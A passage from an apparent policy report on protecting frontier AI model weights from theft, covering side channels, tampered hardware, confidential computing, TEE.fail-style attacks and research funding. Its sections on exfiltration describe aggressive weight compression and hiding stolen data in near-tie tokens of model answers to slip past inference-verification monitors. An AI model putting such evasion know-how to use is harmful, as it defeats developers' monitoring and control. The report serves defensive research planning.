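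A useful project would measure how many bits per hour a skilled team with a fixed budget can recover from a current data centre accelerator. It would test the chip under a real workload, with many other chips running nearby, and repeat the measurements with shielding or deliberate noise. It should also report how much each defence slows the chip and how much electricity it uses. If neighbouring chips masked the signal, operators could save money on shielding. IAPS points out that independent researchers struggle to study these chips because their designs are secret, so the project would probably need a manufacturer's help.

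### Hardware altered before it arrives

An attacker can also tamper with equipment before the data centre receives it. According to IAPS, possible targets include cables, cooling and power systems as well as computing hardware. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky but warns that products from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. Buying from trusted countries can therefore reduce the risk, but it doesn't remove the need for inspection.

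The most serious case is a change to the accelerator itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They ask chipmakers to use anti-tamper technology from design to integration, and operators to inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards. Inspectors can use X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, but these find an extra part on a circuit board much more easily than a small change inside a chip with billions of transistors.

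Large clusters make inspection harder still. Suppose an attacker has altered ten boards out of 100,000, and the operator has a test that always detects an altered board. Testing 1,000 boards at random gives about a 10 per cent chance of finding an altered one, and a 95 per cent chance requires testing about 26,000. A slow test, or one that destroys the board, can't protect a cluster of this size unless the operator knows which boards to suspect.

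A research project could try to make inspection fast and harmless. To test the result, one team would hide known alterations in a large batch of working boards, and another would look for them without knowing how many there were. The second team would have to report its false alarms as well as its finds, because a data centre can't discard thousands of good accelerators. The trial should include changes inside chips, since those are the attacks that worry Thiergart and colleagues most.

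Another approach is to design systems that stay secure when one part is compromised. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one doesn't expose the data. Operators can't easily do the same with accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that few vendors sell the main AI hardware, which also gives buyers little leverage to demand access or changes. A government grant that required the vendor to take part might secure some of that access.

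### Moving weights out unnoticed

Attackers who can read the weights still have to get them out. A one-terabyte model would take about 2.2 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. An attacker who has to stay hidden might manage only a gigabyte a day. The theft would then take 1,000 days, or 250 if the attacker first compressed the model fourfold.

Thieves may be able to compress model weights by more than the assumed fourfold. A company needs its compressed model to run quickly, but a thief only needs to repair the model once, after the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it by training it on about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training run used. Its accuracy on a standard test fell by 1.6 per cent. The paper calls this sixteenfold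 compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold.

They also model the risk of being caught. If *M* is the size of the model, *c* the compression factor and *B* the amount of data the attacker can hide per day, the theft takes

*T* = *M*/(*cB*) days

If the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the attacker each day, the attacker goes undetected over *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table shows this probability for the terabyte example, with a 1 per cent chance of detection per day.

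| Compression | Days needed | Chance of escaping detection | Basis for the compression figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004 per cent | |
| 4 times | 250 | 8 per cent | Companies already serve some models this way |
| 16 times | 63 | 53 per cent | Claimed from a test on a small model |
| 100 times | 10 | 90 per cent | Extrapolation |

The last row is the least certain. Brown and colleagues found that larger models lost less precision when compressed, and they suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. They inferred this figure from errors in the compressed weights and did not show that the repaired model would work as well as the original. The gains may also be smaller when the developer already serves the model in compressed form. If the terabyte file holds 4 bits per weight, for example, cutting to one bit per weight makes the file only four times smaller.

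Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical cap on how much data can leave the isolated area that holds the weights, which would work even if nobody noticed the attack. To stay under the cap, they suggest doing more of the processing inside that area and sending out only the results. They haven't set a level for the cap, and they accept that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

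A consumer service has trouble meeting that condition. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages, or 5,000 words, a day. At about six bytes per word, 100 million users would receive three terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example. Because that traffic is spread over many servers, a cap on each would still slow an attacker who controlled only one. But a cap tight enough to protect the whole service would also stop it from answering customers.

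Brown and colleagues also tested defences that change the weights. They tried to make models harder to compress, and considered altering the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. It needed few resources and was reasonably robust, but it only helps after a theft, and only if the owner can examine the copy. It could still be useful for deterrence, since governments often find it hard to prove publicly who was behind an attack. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked deterrence first for importance.

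A research project should test a cap on outgoing data and a detection system together on a working service. An independent team would try to move a dummy file the size of a model out of the service, using the best compression available. The project would have to report how long that took and how often the defences delayed or blocked ordinary customers.

### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

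An attacker who controls a server can hide stolen data in the wording of the model's answers. Each answer would look normal to a customer, and filters that search for strange text would probably miss the hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those words.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a seed. In this design, a separate trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed repeats the calculation to see which token should have come next. Checking a finished answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

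Honest servers don't always produce the expected token, however, because tiny differences in how chips round and add numbers can change the result when two tokens are almost tied. The method therefore estimates whether such noise could explain each mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues report that, on a model with 30 billion weights, this limited an attacker to using less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to carry stolen data. For a terabyte model with a terabyte of traffic a day, that limit would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

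Whether the system is practical depends on how often it raises false alarms. The paper gives the rate as 0.01 in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. If the rate is per token, a legitimate 1,000-token answer would trigger about ten false alarms at the first rate, while about one such answer in ten would trigger a false alarm at the second. The checking server must also be secure, and because it needs its own copy of the model, the developer has one more machine to protect.

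In a follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. It went off in at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers and missed the simpler of the paper's two attacks every time. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine evidence from many answers, so this result counts against only one way of using their method.

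Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the instant alarm with a test that builds up evidence over many answers. It looks for mismatches that noise rarely causes and compares their frequency with that in trusted traffic. They capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 per cent, provided later traffic resembles the calibration traffic. In simulations with four models, the test caught the simpler attack every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

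An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where honest servers also make mistakes. The new test caught some of these leaks but missed others, including one of about 0.03 bits per token from a 30-billion-weight model. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 270 trillion tokens to steal a terabyte, but fewer than 9,000 to steal a 256-bit encryption key. The method may therefore be good at slowing the theft of weights but still leave smaller secrets exposed.

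Further research should test the method on a live service, where customers' questions change and engineers keep updating the software. Either change could mean that the service no longer matches the calibration traffic. Warr, who co-wrote both papers, works at Anthropic, and companies like it have the traffic and servers that such a trial needs. A public funder could require testing by independent attackers and publication of false-alarm rates as conditions of support.

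### Proving that software cannot leak the weights

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program or circuit meets a written specification in every case the proof covers, whereas testing only checks the cases someone tried. Using formal verification on software that handles model weights could rule out whole classes of mistakes that attackers now search for.

The specification is difficult to write because it has to limit how much someone can learn about the weights from many answers. A ban on revealing anything about them would stop the model from answering, because every answer depends on the weights. Gekker and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant boxes used for encryption keys rest on decades of research into which operations are safe, and that no equivalent research exists for running AI models.

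Checking each operation separately doesn't prevent what Thiergart and colleagues describe as composition attacks, in which someone combines individually permitted operations to get data out. The chip's built-in software could refuse any sequence that the developer hasn't approved. Another option is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify those. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach would work for every way developers use weights, including training, fine-tuning and studying how a model works.

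RAND's design for highly secure inference centres avoids part of this problem by keeping the system small. It would include only the features it needs and use formal methods on the most critical components, including the protocols that pass data between the separated parts. Because the software is fixed, proofs about it would also remain valid for longer, whereas companies that update their software daily would have to keep repairing their proofs.

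The experts' ranking is only indirect evidence for this kind of work. They ranked formal verification ninth for importance, but the project they rated at the workshop aimed to prove that an AI system can't take certain harmful actions, such as copying itself out. That overlaps with protecting weights from human thieves, though someone could rate one highly and not the other.

A good first project would be a small gateway that controls which outputs may leave. The researchers would prove properties of the code that actually runs and publish their assumptions about the hardware. They would then change the software and measure how long it took to update the proof. Outside attackers should look for ways around the assumptions, since a proof about software doesn't cover a radio signal from the chip.

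### Links between data centres

A developer may want to train one model across several sites because no single site has enough electricity or chips. The sites then have to constantly exchange data about the model. This conflicts with a cap on outgoing data, because the legitimate traffic can be as large as the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure whether even several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link from the most capable states, and they list this among their main open questions. Their draft lets sites share an encrypted network but keeps the weights in isolated areas, each inside one facility. These areas may not connect directly to each other, and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that staff carry between sites.

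If the sites must exchange a terabyte of updates every ten seconds, they will make 8,640 exchanges a day, totaling about 8.6 petabytes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative option, that some kinds of training could instead exchange updates by physical media once a day. The training method would then have to work with 8,640 times fewer exchanges.

Security specialists could test whether the encryption devices resist a well-funded attacker who has altered one of them. The devices should also stop traffic when they fail, and researchers would need to find out how to add backups without creating a way around the encryption. Machine learning researchers could look for training methods that need far less communication and show that the resulting models are just as good. Such methods could make the most dangerous links unnecessary, but a funder who thought of this only as a network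 problem might overlook them.

### Problems missing from the experts' lists

The Foundation for American Innovation's comparison lists several more problems inside the data centre. Training a model sends huge amounts of data between accelerators, over networks that have no points where security software can inspect the traffic. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up. Detecting theft at that speed without slowing down training is a research problem that neither IAPS nor the priorities study singles out.

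Other gaps mainly require better practice. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model that let them resume after a failure. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has the weights from that point in training. Existing standards don't cover these copies well enough, but the Foundation for American Innovation says developers can already protect them with strong access and integrity controls. It makes similar recommendations for the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, where one break-in can spread across a whole cluster.

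Thiergart and colleagues also raise the problem of data that an attacker designs to corrupt a model or make it misbehave. They require developers to isolate and screen outside data, even though current detection methods can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers. This problem clearly needs research, but it concerns sabotage more than theft. Another of their open questions, whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, depends mostly on law and access to official records.

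There is also no agreed standard for how much protection an AI data centre needs. IAPS wrote that no security standard existed specifically for such facilities. NIST has since published an initial draft of a guideline, Special Publication 800-239, which describes the main threats and possible solutions. Thiergart and colleagues' draft is more demanding, but it does not specify the required shielding or the limit on outgoing data. Measurements from the projects described above would provide a basis for setting those numbers in both documents.

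## Can chips keep weights secret while computing with them?

Chips already on sale can hide model weights from a machine's administrators and most of its software while the machine uses the weights, often with little slowdown. They offer much weaker protection against someone who can open the machine. The method is called confidential computing, and it takes place in a hardware-isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

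The leading developers want this technology. Gekker and colleagues note that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, that Anthropic has published a joint paper on confidential inference, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems that serve real customers.

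### How confidential inference works

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. With a TEE, it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. When a machine starts, its processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads into the TEE and signs it. The GPU produces a similar signed report about itself. These signed proofs are attestations.
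3. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the chipmakers and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved. If everything fits, it sends the key in a form that only this TEE can read.
4. Software inside the TEE decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
5. A user's prompt arrives encrypted, the GPU computes the answer, and the TEE encrypts the answer before it leaves.

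If an administrator loads altered software at step 2, the fingerprint changes, so the key server withholds the key and the administrator has only an encrypted file.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an outsider read its memory, the machine still passes every check. The developer must also trust several other parts of the system. The table is based on the description in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the TEE in AMD's server processors, and adds the GPU and the key server.

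| Part of the system | Must the developer trust it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the processor and GPU | Yes | Every attestation relies on their keys and built-in software |
| Key server | Yes | It holds the key to the weights |
| Software inside the TEE | Yes | It handles the decrypted weights |
| Whoever hosts the running machine | Yes | They could tamper with the hardware |
| Administrators and software outside the TEE | No | The hardware denies them access |
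| Storage and outside networks | No | They carry only encrypted data |

In a cloud data centre, the same company usually hosts the hardware and administers the machines. AMD designed its chips on the assumption that this company may try to read the data through its administrators' accounts, but will never physically attack the running chips. Ruling out physical attacks is reasonable for a large cloud provider as a business, but less so for every technician it employs. Bribing an employee is one of the attacks RAND expects from a state.

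Machines with several GPUs have another gap. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, examined a server with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, where software outside the TEE manages the links between the GPUs. The attestation doesn't cover that software or the routes it sets up, so a customer can't verify either remotely.

Outsiders also struggle to check NVIDIA's part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only the GPU's kernel module was open source. The team had to infer how some of the other components worked, and reported the weaknesses it found to NVIDIA. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concluded that the system secures bulk data but not always the context around it. For example, the system encrypts the content of messages between the processor and the GPU but leaves some information about the message queue readable.

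Attestations have no common standard, so a developer who uses chips from several makers has to check each maker's attestations differently. Gekker and colleagues suggest funding shared formats and tools for these checks. Such tools would cost little compared with hardware research, and every operator could use them.

### How much speed does it cost?

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought confidential computing to commercial GPUs. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode that gives each protected virtual machine a single GPU. One GPU has too little memory for a frontier model. Even the newer B200 has only about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least six of them. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts the links between GPUs and can protect a group of up to eight as one unit.

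*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run on one B200 server with the protection on and off. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on the B300.

| GPU | Job | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
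| B200 | Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Inference with standard software | 30 to 40 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13 per cent | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Inference | 13 to 27 per cent | Yin and Wang |

An operator with 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,000 more to serve the same customers if the GPUs lost 3 per cent of their speed, and about 37,000 more if they lost 27 per cent.

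Both teams found that the GPU itself computes at almost full speed, so their results conflict less than they appear to. In Yin and Wang's test, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, while transfers between the processor and the GPU ran at about a fifth of theirs. Every transfer must pass through an encrypted channel, and ordinary AI software makes many small transfers because they normally take almost no time.

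Better software can avoid much of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sent the GPU 181 separate commands for each step of text generation. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they sent the commands together, the step took only 1.04 times as long. On the B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed in one kind of job by changing a single setting, and up to 92 per cent in some runs with a short patch.

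Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it accounts for the entire performance loss in Asad and Grunseid's training test. The relative loss may also grow as chips get faster, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter job. The same software lost about 10 per cent of its performance on a slower Blackwell GPU and about 26 per cent on the B300. Studies published in 2024 and 2025 had put the loss on a Hopper GPU's own work at a few per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that one of these studies had already identified transfers to and from the GPU as an important source of delay.

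Both Blackwell studies are preliminary and come from companies with an interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala. Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs on a machine they had for a limited time. Neither team tested models spread over several servers, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Protected GPUs also disable some timing and diagnostic tools that could leak secrets, so engineers can't use them, a drawback that speed tests don't measure.

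Operators and chipmakers profit directly from faster confidential computing, so most performance tuning needs no public money. Independent tests across many servers are a better use of public funds, because every buyer could use the results and vendors have little reason to publish unfavorable ones.

### The weak point in the host processor

Every GPU server also contains a general-purpose processor, the host, which loads data and sends the GPU its commands. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, the isolation of GPU memory and the verification of code both depend on a TEE in this host processor. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists a host TEE among the server's parts. The safety of weights on an NVIDIA chip therefore also depends on a product made by Intel or AMD.

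The draft SL5 standard names a second limit, which is that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A threat model is the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. SL5 covers operations in which a state recruits a technician or gets its own people into the building, so a product whose threat model excludes physical attacks can't meet that level by itself.

Academic researchers showed in 2025 how much this exclusion matters. Three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, extracted secrets from TEEs using a small device attached to a server's memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with an older type of memory (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, also worked on the type in current servers. It requires control of the machine's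 operating system as well as physical access.

The equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than the $1,000 that RAND assumes an amateur attacker can spend. Getting physical access to the machine is more difficult. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that servers in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. A TEE's security therefore depends more on guards and locked racks than its marketing as a hardware protection might suggest.

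In the most damaging result, TEE.fail extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker could run GPU jobs outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. In the sequence described above, the key server would accept the attestation at step 3 and send its key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it.

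This weakens the argument that a guarded building is enough. If the key server accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could take the signing key from a server they own and never go near the developer's data centre. The developer could close that route by releasing keys only to machines it has registered, because the attacker would then have to get past the guards to reach one. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related remedy, in which both the chipmaker and another organisation vouch for each machine.

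Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope, and according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, it plans no firmware update. SC Media reported that neither company intends to issue a fix.

These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. The underlying weakness lies in the circuits that encrypt memory, so fixing it requires new processors rather than new firmware. *TEE Anchor* describes an earlier Intel design for consumer chips that resisted this class of attack by encrypting the same data differently every time. Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* therefore calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

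Memory encryption that resists these attacks without the slowdown of earlier designs would be a well-defined research goal. Chipmakers have little commercial reason to pursue it as long as customers buy chips whose security guarantees exclude these attacks. A purchaser that required this protection could change that, whether or not it funded the research.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Yin and Wang write that access rules protect it, without encryption, which helps explain why computation stays so fast. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there too. If Yin and Wang are right, the weights are unencrypted inside the GPU package. That memory is much harder for an attacker to reach than a removable memory module, but Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection wherever secret data are unencrypted, including the computing cores and the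 memory.

### Leaving the host processor out

One way to remove the dependence on Intel or AMD is to let the accelerator protect itself. Thiergart and colleagues name *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's Ascend 910A AI accelerator, as a promising example. The design treats the entire host as hostile. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a closely related system for the same chip. Dhar also led *Ascend-CC*.

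In GUARDAIN, the weights reach the accelerator in encrypted form. The accelerator removes the host's access to the part of its memory that will hold the weights before decrypting them. It then runs the model, encrypts the result and restores the host's access. The host handles only encrypted data, so extracting secrets from the host processor would help an attacker very little.

A hostile host could still try to add a command to the model's list of operations, such as one that copies the weights out. GUARDAIN checks the whole list before the computation starts and rejects changes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this kind of check as one of two defences against composition attacks.

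The measured slowdown was tiny. Inference slowed by 0.91 per cent for a model with 125 million weights and by 0.028 per cent for one with 8 billion. Training a small language model slowed by 0.16 per cent. The team changed the accelerator's firmware but not its hardware, and programmers could keep using their usual AI software.

These figures come from much smaller systems than a frontier developer's. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and GUARDAIN lets only one customer use a chip at a time. The researchers also left side channels out of scope. The design shows that an accelerator can work without a trusted host, but not that it can withstand a state with access to the building.

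Dhar and colleagues expect the design to work on other accelerators that process models as lists of tasks, including GPUs. American developers are unlikely to protect their weights with Huawei chips, so they would need NVIDIA, Google or another supplier to build something similar. A university can't easily do that because it would need access to the supplier's firmware. A worthwhile grant would therefore include a chipmaker from the start and pay an independent team to attack the result.

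Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that buyers must approach chipmakers before a chip's architecture is fixed. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then.

### Computing on encrypted data

A more radical idea is to never decrypt the weights on the accelerator. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. In a toy version, suppose the secret key is 7 and encryption means multiplying by it. The numbers 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. A computer that doesn't know the key adds them to get 56, and the owner divides by 7 to get the correct sum, 8.

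Anyone could break this toy cipher. Real schemes hide the numbers by adding random noise, which grows with each calculation. The computer has to reduce the noise from time to time before it drowns out the answer, and that takes a lot of computation.

As a result, computing on encrypted data is typically between a thousand and a million times slower than ordinary computing, depending on the task and the hardware. At ten thousand times slower, an answer that now takes five seconds would take about 14 hours. Special chips could narrow the gap, and DARPA has paid for some, but the method would have to become thousands of times faster to compete with a TEE that slows computing by a few per cent.

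Computing on encrypted weights would still require trusted hardware, because some device has to decrypt the answers. If that device decrypted whatever it received, an attacker could send it the encrypted weights, so it would have to restrict what it releases. Still, guarding one key in a small device is far easier than guarding terabytes of weights in thousands of GPUs. That potential gain justifies basic research, but a programme that aims to protect frontier models within five years shouldn't count on it.

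### A device built only for weights

The secure weight module would instead leave the weights readable, but only inside a device built to resist intrusion. A TEE on a standard server relies on dozens of components, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would support only a very short list of commands, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions.

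Gekker and colleagues divide the work into five projects.

| Project | What it would produce | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction-resistant interface | Limits on how much the answers reveal about the weights | May require changes to the models themselves |
| Inference-only accelerator | A chip that can run a model but has no command for copying its weights | Much harder to build than today's devices for storing keys |
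| Tamper-resistance specifications | Requirements for withstanding OC5 attackers | Existing standards don't aim that high |
| Complete module | The accelerator and interface in a tamper-resistant enclosure | Everything else has to work first |
| Attestation, keys and updates | Proof that a module is genuine, and safe ways to maintain it | Someone must control the keys |

The accelerator would keep weights in a write-once store, separate from the memory for prompts and answers, with only fixed connections between the two. An independent monitor on the chip would raise an alarm if it detected an invalid operation. Because the chip would do so little, engineers might be able to prove important properties of it mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

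Developers replace their models every few months but want to use an expensive chip for years. If "write-once" means that a module can hold only one set of weights in its lifetime, each new model would require new hardware. If operators can instead erase and refill the module, attackers could target that procedure too. A large model would also need several modules, and the intermediate results that pass between them would need protection.

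Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 per cent. They expect the accelerator's design to limit speed more than its security features do. This is plausible, since NVIDIA spends billions on making its chips fast and a specialised newcomer would have to keep up. A module that loses 5 per cent to security but uses a three-year-old design could still be far slower than the GPUs it replaces.

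To resist tampering, a module that protects model weights would need sensors that detect intrusion, a way to erase its secrets immediately, a hardened enclosure and defences against side channels. Leading firms estimate that developing this tamper resistance would take 18 months to 4 years. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, already covers tamper resistance, but it wasn't explicitly designed with state attackers in mind.

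If that work began in January 2027, it would finish between July 2028 and January 2031. Only the early end of that range fits the task force's goal of 2028 or 2029. The complete module would take longer, and Gekker and colleagues think it is several years from production. The firms' range is an estimate for a device that nobody has built, so a funder should expect the later date to be at least as likely as the earlier one.

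Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because the module's purpose is to give answers. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a competitor could buy a billion tokens of answers to train on for $10,000.

The proposed interface could make this harder by returning only the most likely words instead of the probability of every word, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding a little random noise, or looking for suspicious patterns of questions. These measures also make the service less useful to some honest customers, and a patient competitor can still learn from plain text. Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for many uses of AI and treat solving it as necessary for the module's full benefit.

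The module's core design is also limited to inference, which better interfaces won't change. The weights are created during training, and researchers need access to them to adjust and study the model, so a thief who can't get into the modules could try the training cluster instead. The module is therefore most useful for finished models that a developer runs in many places or in buildings it doesn't control. The original copy would still need the kind of isolated facility that Thiergart and colleagues describe.

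### Who paid for this work?

Companies employed most of the people behind the measured advances. Confidential.ai and Phala staff ran the Blackwell speed tests. GUARDAIN came from Huawei's research centre in Zurich, where Thorens did his part of the work before moving to ETH Zurich, a public university. Industry interest goes beyond these papers. At NIST's July 2026 workshop on data centre security, Qualcomm staff spoke about confidential computing inside memory chips, and HPE staff spoke about TEEs with attestation by several parties.

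TEE.fail, an attack paper, came from two American universities and a small company. The universities' involvement is only weak evidence of public funding, because foundations and corporate gifts also pay for university research.

The secure weight module has been proposed but not built. Gekker and colleagues, who come from companies, think tanks and non-profit organisations, thank individuals in their acknowledgements but name no funder. A non-profit task force wrote the SL5 draft, whose acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but also name no funder.

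These papers are too few to show who funds the field as a whole, but they fit the expectation that companies will fund faster products and designs for their own chips, while funding for work that exposes weaknesses in those products comes from elsewhere. Intel and AMD have declared physical attacks on their TEEs out of scope, so there is little reason to expect them to pay for more research on such attacks.

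## Who funds this research today, and how much of it is about weights?

NIST's budget has a line for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, but none for protecting model weights. No other government body appears to publish a total for this research either, so the only figures available are for individual programmes. They add up to a great deal of public money for AI research and a modest amount for AI security, but almost none of it is publicly earmarked for preventing the theft of weights.

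### Sorting the money by purpose

The table below gives each programme one label, based on its main purpose as the funder describes it. A programme is "aimed" if its stated purpose includes stopping people from stealing weights. It is "useful" if it has another purpose but its results could go into a defence such as confidential computing or a secure data centre. "Other" covers different kinds of AI security, such as keeping a model from misbehaving, and AI research that has little to do with security. A programme marked "other" may still contain a useful project.

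| Funder and programme | Amount | Date | Recipients | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, from gifts and its own income | Not published | Reports from 2024 to 2026 | RAND's researchers | Aimed |
| US Congress, for NIST's AI research | At least $55 million, including up to $10 million for CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | NIST | Useful |
| US Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million loan | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | CAISI | Other |
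| DARPA and the National Science Foundation, AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Announced June 2026 | US universities | Other |
| NIST, two AI centres | $20 million | December 2025 | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation | Other |
| US Department of Energy, Genesis Mission | Up to $5 billion | July 2026 | 278 projects | Other |
| ARIA (UK), Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024 | Research teams | Other |
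| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £15 million | July 2025 | Research teams | Other |
| European Commission, help with assessing AI risks | About €9 million | 2025 | Contractors | Other |
| Venture investors | $80 million | September 2025 | Irregular | Useful |
| Chipmakers and AI companies, own research | Not published | Continuing | Their own staff | Useful |

Adding these amounts together makes no sense because some cover one year and others several, and the Genesis Mission's $5 billion is a ceiling that would make up most of the total.

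NIST's label is the least certain. The statement accompanying the spending deal, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, directs the $55 million to AI research and "measurement science". The table lists this money as useful because NIST has drafted a security guideline for AI data centres, but NIST's cybersecurity budget may fund that guideline instead.

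The table probably misses much useful work. Universities can study side channels and attacks on processors with ordinary computer security grants that never mention AI. Defence and intelligence agencies may also fund secret research. Nevo says the US government keeps some of its anti-tamper technology from industry, which suggests that the public has already paid for some relevant research that AI developers can't use.

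### AI Forge: fifteen challenges, none about stolen weights

AI Forge is a US programme of short, university-led research projects. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, and in close collaboration with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for applicants, sets out 15 research challenges in three areas.

| Area | The five challenges | Closest link to weights |
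|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: understanding why a model behaves as it does | Causes of behaviour; failures after long interactions; automated explanations; decisions by AI agents; judging science done by AI | None |
| Control: making a model do what its operators intend | Models that know their limits; provenance; sandboxes for agents; correction during use; tests that predict performance | Sandboxes and provenance |
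| Adversarial robustness: working reliably under attack | Poisoned training data; attackers who adapt; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; benchmarks | Spotting attackers who probe a model |

The sandbox challenge comes closest to weight security. A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and DARPA wants sandboxes that stop an AI agent from leaking or exfiltrating sensitive data while it works. Such a sandbox might also stop an agent from copying out a model's weights, but it would not protect them from a bribed technician, an altered chip or a radio antenna outside the building.

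The provenance challenge is to create a verifiable record of where every part of an AI system came from, using tools such as cryptographic signatures and secure registries. This record helps an operator notice that someone has changed a model, but doesn't help much if someone has only copied it. Research on adaptive attackers might help detect distillation because it looks for suspicious patterns of interaction, but it is about attackers who want to find a system's weaknesses.

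The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named interpretability, control and adversarial robustness as the three research areas. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the list of challenges within those areas. Weight security was not one of the three areas, so its absence from the list doesn't show that the participants consider theft unimportant.

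DARPA justifies the programme with an argument similar to the one for funding weight security. It argues that private industry underfunds the programme's challenges because they have no immediate commercial payoff. NSF repeated this argument when it announced the programme. The US government has therefore already accepted that the market neglects some AI security research, and has applied that view to problems related to weight security.

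The awards are small. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" that last up to a year. DARPA expects to fund several each year. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overhead. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million.

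Far more institutions have shown interest than have received awards. DARPA reports nearly 130 university responses to its request. GovSignals counts 129 participating institutions but no active projects yet, and its *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first round of applications as closed.

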